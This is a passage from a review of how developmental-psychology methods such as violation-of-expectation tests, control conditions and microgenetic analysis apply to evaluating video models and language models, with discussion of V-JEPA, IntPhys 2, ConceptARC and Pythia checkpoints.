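where the bars mean that the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers are added up. The surprise score for a pair of videos is then

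*S* = *E*(impossible) − *E*(possible)

A positive score counts as correct, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

For IntPhys videos about object permanence, Garrido and colleagues report an average error of about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. The mean difference within pairs was 0.0078, so the violation raised the error by only about 1.4 per cent. Errors varied more than that among the possible videos, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Comparing an impossible video with an unrelated possible one would therefore mostly show which scene was harder to predict.

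Judging single videos is therefore harder than judging pairs. For single videos, Garrido and colleagues got better results from the highest error in each video than from the average, because the peak depends less on how complicated the rest of the scene is. Judging videos singly can also reveal a bias that doesn't show up when comparing pairs. In *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, Moore, Oakes and colleagues describe tests of early AI systems for a US defence research programme. All of those systems were more likely to judge a plausible scene implausible than the reverse. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark extends the method from objects to agents.

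Using prediction error avoids one of the two inferences that Paulus criticises, the inference from staring to surprise. Staring can come from fear or disgust, whereas a model's prediction error measures surprise by definition. Researchers must still infer that the violation caused the surprise, because a model may predict the impossible video badly for an unrelated reason, such as an awkward movement elsewhere in the scene.

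### What V-JEPA could detect

Garrido and colleagues used three sets of paired videos, all of which test principles from infant research:

| Benchmark | Videos | What it tests | V-JEPA's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | About 360, computer-generated | Object permanence, continuity of movement, constancy of shape | 98% |
| GRASP | About 4,000, computer-generated | Ten properties, including support, gravity, solidity and collision | 66% |
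| InfLevel-lab | About 4,000, filmed | Object permanence, gravity, solidity | 62% |

They also tested 20 untrained networks with random parameters. A network that has learned nothing should score 50 per cent. If it scores higher, the videos probably contain some clue unrelated to physics. For example, the untrained networks averaged 58.4 per cent on GRASP's videos about support, which test whether an object falls when nothing holds it up. The gap between trained and untrained networks is therefore more informative than the raw score.

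To examine individual properties, Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller version of V-JEPA five times. On IntPhys, these models averaged 84 to 86 per cent on each property, against 51 to 52 per cent for untrained networks. On GRASP, they averaged 98.1 per cent for support, 74.9 for gravity, 70.7 for object permanence and 62.0 for inertia, while the untrained networks scored 54 to 59 per cent on all four. But the trained models did not do significantly better than untrained ones on GRASP's tests of solidity, collision or constancy of colour, or on InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity.

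The InfLevel failures may reflect limited memory more than a poor grasp of physics. In those tests, an earlier clip shows whether a container is intact, such as whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time, so it cannot use that clip. Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if every container were intact. V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of the untrained networks, which suggests that the relabelled pairs were no longer well matched. Garrido and colleagues also suggest that the failures on collisions and solidity in GRASP may occur because the frame rate is too low, because the training videos contain too few such interactions, or because a learner needs to handle objects itself.

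Researchers also have to choose how many frames the model receives before it predicts the rest. Garrido and colleagues tried several context lengths for every model, including the untrained networks, and reported the best result for each property. Their scores therefore show what the models can do under favourable settings. Researchers don't adjust an infant's memory to suit each property they test. When V-JEPA received two frames of context for every property, its scores fell only slightly. For IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues avoided the choice by taking the lowest error over all context lengths at each starting frame. V-JEPA also did well on the benchmark's private test set, which has 3,600 videos for each property.

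On that private set, the largest V-JEPA model made somewhat fewer errors than people when judging single videos. Its error rates were 19 per cent for object permanence, 22 for shape and 30 for continuity, compared with 24, 26 and 38 for people. Both usually did worse when the violation happened behind another object. However, the human results are a weak standard for comparison. For *IntPhys* (2018), 540 people recruited online were each paid a dollar to rate 40 videos, which took about seven minutes. The paper attributes people's near-chance results in one condition to limited attention. The smaller V-JEPA model had error rates of about 40 per cent on single videos but did nearly as well as the larger one on pairs.

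### Does the model have to predict representations?

Garrido and colleagues compared V-JEPA with VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and with two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which process video as well as text. The three comparison models scored only slightly above the untrained networks. The language models had to answer a written question about which of two videos was impossible, which added task demands. Gemini refused to choose 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and each refusal counted as an error. But Qwen usually assigned nearly equal probabilities to the two answers, so its failure was not just due to how it wrote its answer.

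Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned representation is enough for a model to acquire some intuitive physics. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure and found the same effect in V-JEPA 2, Meta's successor to V-JEPA, and in their own model, SALT.

It is less clear whether a model needs to predict learned representations instead of pixels to do well on IntPhys. Cosmos, a video-generation model, scored 85 per cent in a later test by some of the same researchers, who class it as a pixel-prediction model. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos using the activations inside V-JEPA 2. The probes' accuracy jumped from about 50 per cent to between 85 and 95 per cent roughly a third of the way through the network. The largest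 VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, so the surprise score may miss information that a network contains. However, probe accuracy does not show that VideoMAEv2 can use that information.

### Training video and innate knowledge

V-JEPA's main training set was HowTo100M, about 15 years of instructional videos on subjects such as cooking. When Garrido and colleagues cut it to 128 hours, or about 0.1 per cent, V-JEPA still scored above 70 per cent on every IntPhys property. The kind of video mattered more than the amount. A model trained only on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing something, scored close to chance. A model with only 115 million parameters scored over 85 per cent when trained on all of HowTo100M.

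However, the 128 hours count only unique video. The researchers kept total training the same, equivalent to 30 years of video, so the model saw those 128 hours about two thousand times. The result shows that the model does not need many different scenes, but not that it learns quickly.

Garrido and colleagues use these results to challenge a strong form of Elizabeth Spelke's core knowledge hypothesis, which holds that humans have innate or early-developing systems for representing objects, numbers, agents and other basic features of the world. They argue that such knowledge does not have to be hardwired, because V-JEPA has no built-in representation of objects.

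That is a reasonable conclusion about what a learning system needs in principle, but the result is much weaker evidence about infants, who could still have innate knowledge even if another system can learn the same thing from video. Infants and V-JEPA also differ in which tests they pass. Margoni and colleagues cite evidence that infants of two and a half months detect a violation of solidity, in which one object seems to pass through another. V-JEPA did no better than an untrained network on solidity.

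### IntPhys 2

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *IntPhys 2*, because IntPhys had become too easy for the best models. It has 1,416 videos of realistic computer-generated scenes, and the camera moves in many of them. Objects go out of view for longer than in the earlier benchmarks, so the model has to remember more. The videos test permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure).

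Each scene consists of four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick obstacle in the way, and either changes direction or rolls straight on. The ball can change direction only if it hits the obstacle, and can roll straight on only if there is no obstacle. Each movement is therefore possible in one video and impossible in another, so a model cannot succeed by always assigning higher surprise to the same movement.

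Bordes and colleagues measured prediction error in the video-prediction models, and asked the multimodal language models whether each video was plausible. The accuracies on IntPhys and on the main part of IntPhys 2 were:

| Subject | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
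| People | Not given | 96.4% |

V-JEPA's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly chance. The IntPhys 2 scores may even overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. People did far better than the models. Three people rated each video after watching ten plausible examples, and the majority rating was used.

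Memory may explain much of the drop, since V-JEPA works on short stretches of video and has to keep track of objects it can no longer see. The models also stayed close to chance when the camera was fixed, so camera movement was not the main problem. Success on IntPhys therefore does not carry over reliably to more complicated scenes. It is unclear from the drop alone whether the model lacks the expectation or cannot retain the information it needs to apply it.

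These scores date from mid-2025, so they may understate what current models can do. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) later used IntPhys 2 to test a model trained on video from children's head cameras, with limited success. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (November 2026) introduced IntPhys-X, whose pairs can be told apart only by using both sound and vision. IntPhys-X scores video models and multimodal language models on the same pairs without asking questions in words.

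### Does the surprise come from the violation?

All surprise scores so far average the error over the whole picture. If an object vanishes in one corner, most of the score comes from parts of the scene where nothing impossible happened. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) therefore asked whether the extra error appears at the place and time of the violation.

For each pair, they found the first frame in which the relevant object differed between the possible and impossible videos, then marked the patches of the picture where the object appeared in only one video. The global score averages the difference in error over the whole picture, while the local score uses only the marked patches after the violation begins.

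They applied both scores to a small V-JEPA model that they had trained on video from cameras worn by young children. The test was Physical Concepts, a set of paired videos covering five physical principles. At an early checkpoint, after 10,000 training steps, the 150 pairs divided as follows:

| | Global score correct | Global score wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local score correct | 47 | 24 | 71 |
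| Local score wrong | 19 | 60 | 79 |
| Total | 66 | 84 | 150 |

The global score was right for 66 of the 150 pairs (44 per cent) and the local score for 71 (47 per cent). Although their accuracy was similar, the two scores gave different results for 43 pairs (28.7 per cent). In 19 of the 66 pairs where the global score was right, the local score was negative, meaning that the error at the site of the violation was higher in the possible video. The global score was right in those 19 pairs because of error elsewhere in the picture.

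Xu and Cai give an example of each kind of disagreement. In one pair, the local score was 0.069 but the global score was −0.017, so averaging over the whole picture hid a correct response to the violation. In another, the local score was −0.032 but the global score was 0.0007.

Xu and Cai suggest that a local score may be negative because the possible video sometimes contains movement that is missing from the impossible one, and movement is hard to predict. If a ball disappears, for example, the model only has to predict an empty background. This would make some impossible events easier to predict than the possible ones, but Xu and Cai have not yet tested the idea.

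The local score can also be lower than the global score. On the continuity videos in Physical Concepts, a model trained on a different set of children's head-camera recordings scored about 80 per cent globally but 54 per cent locally. The large V-JEPA model trained on internet video scored about 68 per cent globally and 73 per cent locally. The first model's apparent success at continuity therefore depended largely on errors away from the violation. Infant researchers have met the same problem with total looking time. Xu and Cai cite an eye-tracking study by Henny Yeung and colleagues that detected infants' sensitivity to unexpected events from where they looked, but not from their total looking time.

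### Following surprise through training

Xu and Cai also followed their model from its random starting parameters to the end of training at step 83,250. At the start, the global and local scores agreed on about 89 per cent of the Physical Concepts pairs. Agreement fell to about 59 per cent at step 12,000 and returned to about 89 per cent by the end.

Agreement includes pairs that both scores get wrong, so it can rise without the model learning any physics. At the final checkpoint, the scores agreed on 89 per cent of pairs, but accuracy was still close to 50 per cent. If each score is right about half the time, both must be right on about 45 per cent of pairs and both wrong on about 45 per cent. The rise in agreement shows only that the error at the violation and the error in the whole picture came to rank pairs the same way more often. The earlier agreement cannot reflect knowledge of physics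 either, because the network was untrained. The results therefore do not show a U-shaped path of development, in which an ability is lost and then recovered, even though they resemble one.

Among the pairs that both scores classified correctly, the average local score rose steadily during training while the average global score stayed low. Accuracy improved much less, with local accuracy on IntPhys rising from about 50 per cent to the mid-50s. The model had not become much better at telling possible events from impossible ones, although plotting only the average local score for correct pairs would make its expectation appear to strengthen steadily.

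The size of scores is also hard to compare across checkpoints, because V-JEPA predicts its own representations, which change as it trains. The difference between a local score of 0.07 at one checkpoint and 0.14 at another may partly reflect that change, much as a doubled difference in looking time does not mean doubled surprise. Accuracy is safer to compare because it depends only on which video in each pair produces the larger error.

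Li and colleagues' SALT model could let researchers compare the size of surprise scores more directly across training checkpoints. Li and colleagues first train one network, the teacher, to reconstruct pixels, then freeze it and train a second network to predict its representations. Because the teacher is frozen, every checkpoint of the second network has the same targets. The second network's prediction error during training also closely tracked its later accuracy at classifying videos (R² = 0.95), whereas V-JEPA's training error is a poor guide to the quality of its representations.

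## Ruling out simpler explanations of a correct answer

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans became famous as an animal that could think. He answered questions by tapping his hoof and seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. Some observers suspected that his trainer was giving him the answers, but Hans also answered correctly when the trainer was absent, and an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine.

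The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested other explanations. As Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans was watching for slight changes of expression that showed him when to stop tapping. The questioners seemed to make these changes involuntarily, and Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

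Sending the trainer away had ruled out a trick by the trainer, but not help from whoever else asked the question. A control condition only tests the explanation it was built for, so the researcher has to think of the explanations first:

1. State the ability that a correct answer is supposed to show.
2. List simpler ways of reaching the same answer.
3. For each one, build a condition in which the simpler way and the ability lead to different answers.

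Kozzy Voudouris, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, applies this reasoning to a nineteenth-century report of a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle and pressing the latch. If the cat understood the latch, it should be able to open a slightly different door. If it was imitating people, it must have seen people open doors. If it had learned by trial and error, it would probably fail on a door with a new design, and if it had linked the action to the door's colour, it might fail once the door was repainted.

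A control can also introduce a new shortcut. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should learn from studies of animal cognition, and describe a test of whether macaques could judge the number of items in a picture. More items usually cover more of the picture, so the experimenters kept the total area constant. But this made the items smaller when there were more of them, so a monkey could have used item size instead of number. The experimenters needed another condition in which size varied irregularly, and they used seven sets of pictures in all.

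### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007, J. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants prefer characters who help others. The infants watched a puppet show in which a wooden circle with eyes tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one episode a triangle pushed the climber to the top, and in the other a square pushed it to the bottom. The experimenters then encouraged each infant to reach for the helper or the hinderer. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

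Hamlin and colleagues ran control experiments to test simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement, and the infants in them showed no clear preference. But Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed in 2012 that the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top of the hill, and never in the hinderer's episode, so the infants might simply have liked the bouncing.

Scarf's group restaged the show in three conditions. When the climber bounced only at the top, infants tended to choose the helper. When it bounced only at the bottom, after the hinderer had pushed it down, they tended to choose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, they split evenly between the two. Infants' choices followed the bouncing, regardless of which character had helped.

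Hamlin replied in 2015 with new experiments. She argued that Scarf's version differed from hers in small ways that might have kept infants from seeing that the climber was trying to get up the hill. For example, the climber's eyes did not stay pointed uphill. If the infants did not see that goal, they could not have preferred the helper for helping, and they might have chosen based only on the bouncing.

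A much larger study, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories and analysed data from 567 infants. About 49 per cent of those who saw the climber chose the helper. In a control condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object, and about 56 per cent of infants chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from the 50 per cent expected by chance. This is strong evidence against the original result, though infants might still judge helpers and hinderers in some other situation.

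Researchers who turn infant studies into tests for AI need to know about disputes like this one. Between 2007 and 2012, someone could reasonably have built a benchmark that treated preferring the helper as the infant-like answer. A model that showed no preference would have looked less developed than a six-month-old, but it would have matched the infants in the 37 laboratories. Estimates of the age at which children acquire an ability can also change. Early work suggested that four-year-olds could make transitive inferences (if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then A is bigger than C), but later studies that controlled for shortcuts put the age at about five.

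### Controls for language models

Researchers can test for the most common shortcuts in language models with a few standard conditions:

| Simpler way to a correct answer | Condition that tests for it |
|---|---|
| Recalling the item from the training text | New items that need the same ability |
| Preferring the first option, or a familiar phrase | Every order of the options, and several wordings |
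| Using a feature that should not matter | Change that feature and keep the correct answer |
| Overlooking the detail that decides the answer | Change that detail so that the correct answer reverses |
| Guessing | More items for each rule, and repeated runs |

Recall is hard to rule out even when researchers can search the training text, because a search for exact wording misses paraphrases. A model may also work out the answer from similar questions without having seen that one, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. New test items therefore need to differ from the published ones in more than names and numbers.

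Animals can also succeed by memorising. *Position* describes chimpanzees that learned to pick the picture matching a sample and were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate responses instead of a general matching rule. In a similar task, pigeons memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule when there were up to 768.

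The order of the answer options is easier to control for. When each question appears in both orders, a model that always picks the first option scores 50 per cent. A stricter method gives credit only when the model is right in both orders, so that model scores zero and random guessing scores 25 per cent.

Mitchell and her collaborator Martha Lewis changed features that should not matter in a set of letter puzzles. In one puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to make the analogous change to pqrs. An earlier study had found that GPT-3 did about as well as people on several kinds of analogy, including these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell told the solver to use a made-up alphabet that either put some letters in a different order or replaced letters with symbols such as %. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse.

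Changing a crucial detail of a story so that the correct answer reverses catches a different mistake. A model that responds only to the story's general look will still give its usual answer, as some models did when researchers made the bag in a well-known false-belief story transparent.

### What lies behind a correct answer in ConceptARC

Mitchell's group has used several of these controls on its coloured-grid puzzles, which each give a few examples of a hidden rule. The puzzles come from *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) and fall into 16 groups, each built around a simple concept such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". People did far better on them than the AI systems of the time.

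In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) later gave all 480 test grids to three models that reason at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each grid as an array of numbers, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. Team members judged whether the rule a model stated with each answer was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

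In one puzzle, Claude stated the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, using the colour numbers to break ties, and removing the first two. That happened to fit the examples, but the numbers were only an arbitrary code for colours, and Gemini got the new grid wrong. In other puzzles, an unintended rule gave the right grid. For instance, Claude found the bottom shape in a stack by looking for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it.

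The results with number grids were as follows. The models could also write and run computer code, and the four columns on the right divide up the correct grids only:

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
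| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The model o3 was slightly more accurate than people. But for more than a quarter of its correct grids, it gave a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7 per cent for people.

Mitchell's comparison of about 70 per cent for models with 90 per cent for people excludes the 18.8 per cent of people's rules that the team could not classify, often because they were unclear or missing. The size of the gap is uncertain because the figure for people would be 74 per cent, about the same as for the models, if all of these counted as failures, and 93 per cent if they all counted as intended. People also saw coloured pictures instead of numbers, so they could not have used the number codes as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given numbers might use some of the same shortcuts.

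The rules the models stated matched their grids in 92 to 98 per cent of the cases the team could check, but a rule can match a grid even if the model didn't use it to produce that grid.

Beger and colleagues also repeated 48 of the tests three times. Each model's overall accuracy was stable, but its answers to individual puzzles varied. Claude was right every time or wrong every time on only 52 per cent of the puzzles, and o3 on 81 per cent. For every model, the team classified the rule the same way across all three runs only a little more than half the time. One run may therefore be enough to estimate a model's average accuracy, but not to determine how it solves a particular puzzle.

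### New puzzles and new symbols

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles based on the same 16 concepts. Eight open-weight models averaged 54 per cent on the original puzzles and 31 per cent on the new ones. The originals have been public since 2023, so the models may have seen them in training. But some of the new puzzles may be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for example, the solver must draw the count as coloured stripes over the original grid instead of as a separate bar. Testing people on both sets would help to separate these explanations.

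The new puzzles each have ten test grids, which makes lucky answers easier to spot. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model, got 63 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. It would have solved all ten in about 63 per cent of the puzzles if it had either mastered each rule or missed it completely, and in about 1 per cent if it had had the same 63 per cent chance on every grid. The actual 23 per cent is between the two, so the model seems to have mastered some rules and only partly grasped many others.

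Mondorf and colleagues also applied controls to the model's activations. Puzzles that needed the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tended to produce similar activations. At the point in the network where this effect was strongest, a puzzle was closer to one with the same operation than to one with a different operation 73.4 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Puzzles that share an operation might also look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only puzzles with similar-looking grids, and the figure fell only to 71.6 per cent. Appearance therefore explains little of the result, but the researchers have not shown that the model uses this information to solve the puzzles.

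Beger and colleagues tested the effect of the number code with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and two harder sets of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as ! for 0 and ? for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Over two runs, average accuracy fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues suggest that the model had become too closely fitted to the usual numbers during training.

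### Transitive inference in GPT-4o

Rane and colleagues used a similar series of controls to test whether GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could make transitive inferences. In the simplest version, they told it how A, B and C compared and asked about A and C, and it always answered correctly. They then gave it chains of seven items, compared using either "bigger than" or the sign ">". The items were animals in order of size, animals in the reverse order, or random strings of characters.

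| Version of the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short chain of letters | 100% |
| Animals in their true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Order learned only from feedback | 40% |

With animals in their true order, the model could answer from what it had learned about animals without making any inference. It could not do this with the random strings, yet it still scored 92 per cent. With the reversed animals, the statements in the prompt contradict what is true of real animals. The lower score there suggests that the model's knowledge of animals interfered with its answers, but it does not show that the model was unable to make the inference.

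The last version came from animal research. The experimenters put seven unrelated words in an order, A to G, and showed the model two neighbouring words at a time. The model picked one, and the experimenters told it whether it was correct. A was always correct against B, B against C, and so on. After 60 trials, they tested pairs that the model had not seen together, such as B and F. They left out A and G because A had always been correct and G always incorrect, so the model could have answered pairs containing either word without using the order.

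GPT-4o learned each pair within three to five trials but did no better than chance on the new pairs. Rane and colleagues conclude that it lacked a general ability for transitive inference. The results better support the narrower conclusion that the model could usually follow an order stated in the prompt but did not work one out from feedback. It may have treated the six pairs as separate facts to remember, as the chimpanzees did with their 17 responses.

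In the longer written chains, the model was also more accurate on pairs that were further apart in the order, so B against F was easier than B against D. People, pigeons and macaques show the same effect. But similar errors don't prove that they all use the same method, and some accounts of the animal results rely on learned associations while others rely on rules.

### When a control is unfair to the model

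A control condition can add task demands. *Position* recommends being adversarial towards explanations but not towards the subject, which means trying hard to find a simpler explanation for a success while also making sure that the subject can see the material, understand the task and give the required response. Otherwise, a failure is weak evidence that the subject lacks the ability being tested.

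When Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures of the ConceptARC grids instead of numbers, the share of correct grids understated how often the models found the intended rule. Even with computer code to help, o3 produced the correct grid only 29 per cent of the time, but it stated the intended rule 40 per cent of the time. Gemini produced 6 per cent of the grids correctly and stated the intended rule for 23.5 per cent. The models often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place.

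Formatting can have a similar effect. In the number version without computer code, Claude's score rose from 60 to 72.5 per cent when the team accepted correct grids in the wrong format, for example with brackets or commas the instructions had not asked for. This made little or no difference to the scores of o3 and Gemini.

The altered letter and grid puzzles are open to the same objection. A made-up alphabet requires the solver to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list as well as see the analogy. Replacing digits with symbols may change how the text divides into tokens, which may make rows and columns harder for the model to track. GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so its success cannot have depended entirely on the digits.

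A researcher can also separate these possibilities by asking the model to copy a grid of symbols, or to say which symbol is in the third row and second column, before giving it the symbol puzzles. With the made-up alphabet, the researcher can ask which letter comes next. Failure on the puzzle is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability if it can answer these simpler questions, and uninformative if it can't.

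Researchers also need to check the test items. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed their new puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2 per cent that were ambiguous or inconsistent. One of the original ConceptARC puzzles had a misplaced cell in an example, but excluding that puzzle hardly changed the results.

Even a fair item can give a system too little information to learn from. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the new puzzles, with three examples of each rule, and it got 18 per cent of the test grids right. With 24 examples of each rule, the same kind of network got 77 per cent right. The low first score was due more to the small number of examples than to any fixed limit on the rules the network could learn.

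## Telling gradual change from sudden change

Once a test has suitable controls, a researcher can repeat it at successive checkpoints and plot the scores. The shape of the curve depends partly on how the ability develops and partly on the researcher's choices, such as how often to test and how to score the answers.

Infrequent testing can make an infant's uneven progress look like a single abrupt change. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) asked parents in 11 families to note every day which of 32 motor skills, such as crawling and standing, their infant had shown. This produced 261 usable records, each following one skill in one infant. Only 15.7 per cent of the daily records showed a single abrupt change. In the rest, the skill came and went, and one infant switched between standing and not standing 21 times. When the researchers deleted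 days from the records to imitate monthly visits, 92.7 per cent appeared to show a single abrupt change.

When the measure is a quantity instead of a yes or no, infrequent testing can make sudden change look gradual. Adolph and colleagues cite daily measurements showing that an infant could grow 1.65 centimetres in a day and then not at all for days or weeks. Measuring only a few times a year smooths these spurts into the curve of a standard growth chart.

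### How often to test

Adolph and colleagues point out that researchers need to know the shape of a change to decide how often to test, but have to test to find out the shape. Saved checkpoints avoid this problem because researchers can test a few, find the interval in which the score changes, and then go back and test every checkpoint within it.

Researchers can tell gradual change from sudden change only if someone saved checkpoints at the right points in training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that each model in the open Pythia family has 154 checkpoints. The developers saved the untrained network, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. A step is one update of the parameters, and each step in Pythia uses about 2 million tokens. Eleven of the checkpoints therefore fall in the first 0.4 per cent of training.

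Early checkpoints matter because models change quickly at the start of training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that after 10 to 100 steps, models gave higher probabilities to words related in meaning to their context. Checkpoints saved every thousand steps would miss this. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tested several open models about once every 20 billion tokens. Pythia learns most of its information about grammar and word meaning between about 2 and 20 billion tokens, so the first test at that spacing would come when this phase was nearly over.

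Doubling the interval between checkpoints each time leaves wide gaps later in training, which can make gradual change look sudden. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) tested the first stage of OLMo 3's training at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 1,024,000, with closer spacing after that. Any change between steps 512,000 and 1,024,000 would appear as one jump. Pythia's schedule, which doubles at first and then becomes even, avoids wide gaps both early and late in training.

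Scores also fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) used a moving average over 20 checkpoints to make trends easier to see, because its scores were noisy, especially on grammar. But a moving average would spread a real jump over several checkpoints, so it is safer to plot the raw scores as well.

### What to plot the scores against

The scale of the horizontal axis can change the apparent shape of a curve. If a score rises by one point every 1,000 steps, it reaches 1 after 1,000 steps, 10 after 10,000 and 100 after 100,000. On an ordinary axis, this is a straight line. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same space, the score seems to stay near zero for a long time and then shoot up.

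Researchers also have to choose a unit for measuring training, such as steps or tokens. Tokens seem closest to a child's experience, but Michaelov and colleagues found that token counts explained the timing of changes no better than step counts did. Models that processed about 0.5 million tokens per step generally changed in fewer steps than the Pythia models, which processed about 2 million, and the difference is larger when measured in tokens. Step counts are also a problem when training has several stages, as in OLMo 3, where the count restarts at each stage.

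Compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, allows comparisons between models of different sizes. It can also include earlier training. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* tracked models as they were adapted to new languages, and included the compute used to train the original model.

A researcher can also plot checkpoints' scores against pretraining loss instead of training time. Pretraining loss measures a model's average error in predicting text, so a lower loss means better predictions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores on two sets of exam questions rose sharply once the loss fell below a certain value. However, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do, so two models with the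 same loss may not be at the same stage.

### Random seeds as individual children

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the text. Runs with different seeds are the nearest equivalent to different children. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the one existing run at each size, this made 50 runs.

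Most runs of the same size followed similar paths. In the two exceptions, both 410-million-parameter models, loss suddenly spiked and accuracy dropped. A researcher with only one of these runs could have mistaken a training fault for a normal stage of development. Parameter statistics showed that both runs had left the usual path well before their scores fell.

Runs with similar scores did not always get the same questions right. From about step 10,000, two runs of the same size agreed on individual answers with a kappa of only about 0.5. The runs differed less than children do, because all of them used the same network design and collection of text.

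Researchers should plot each run as well as the average, because an average can make sudden changes look gradual. If ten runs each jump from 0 to 100 per cent at a different step, their average climbs ten points at a time, although no model improved gradually. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, likewise criticises studies that report only group results and treat differences between individuals as noise.

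### The microgenetic method and overlapping waves

Robert Siegler used microgenetic studies to observe changes in children's thinking as they happened. According to *The microgenetic method* (1991), researchers must test children frequently and analyse each child's behaviour trial by trial.

*Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) shows why averages are not enough. For about 15 years, psychologists had believed that children in their first two years of school add small numbers by counting up from the larger one. For 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". Their evidence was that children took longer as the size of the smaller number increased. Siegler found the same pattern when he averaged all the trials. But the children reported five strategies in total, and most used at least three. They reported counting up from the larger number on only 36 per cent of trials.

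The timings supported these reports. When children said they had counted up from the larger number, the size of the smaller number explained 86 per cent of the variation in how long they took. When they reported another strategy, it always explained less than 40 per cent.

Siegler and Eric Jenkins then gave nine four- and five-year-olds seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions. None of the children showed signs of knowing the strategy at the start, but seven discovered it, some in the first five sessions and others after the 25th. A few were unaware of using it, and said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. After Siegler and Jenkins introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to solve by counting from one, the new strategy's share of the trials on which children counted rose from 15 to 65 per cent within two sessions.

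Siegler later described this kind of development as overlapping waves. Macmillan's *The overlapping-waves model* summarizes the idea as children of any one age using several strategies and relying more on the advanced ones as they gain experience. On this view, the useful measure is how often a child uses each strategy, and it makes little sense to look for the exact day the child changed from one to another.

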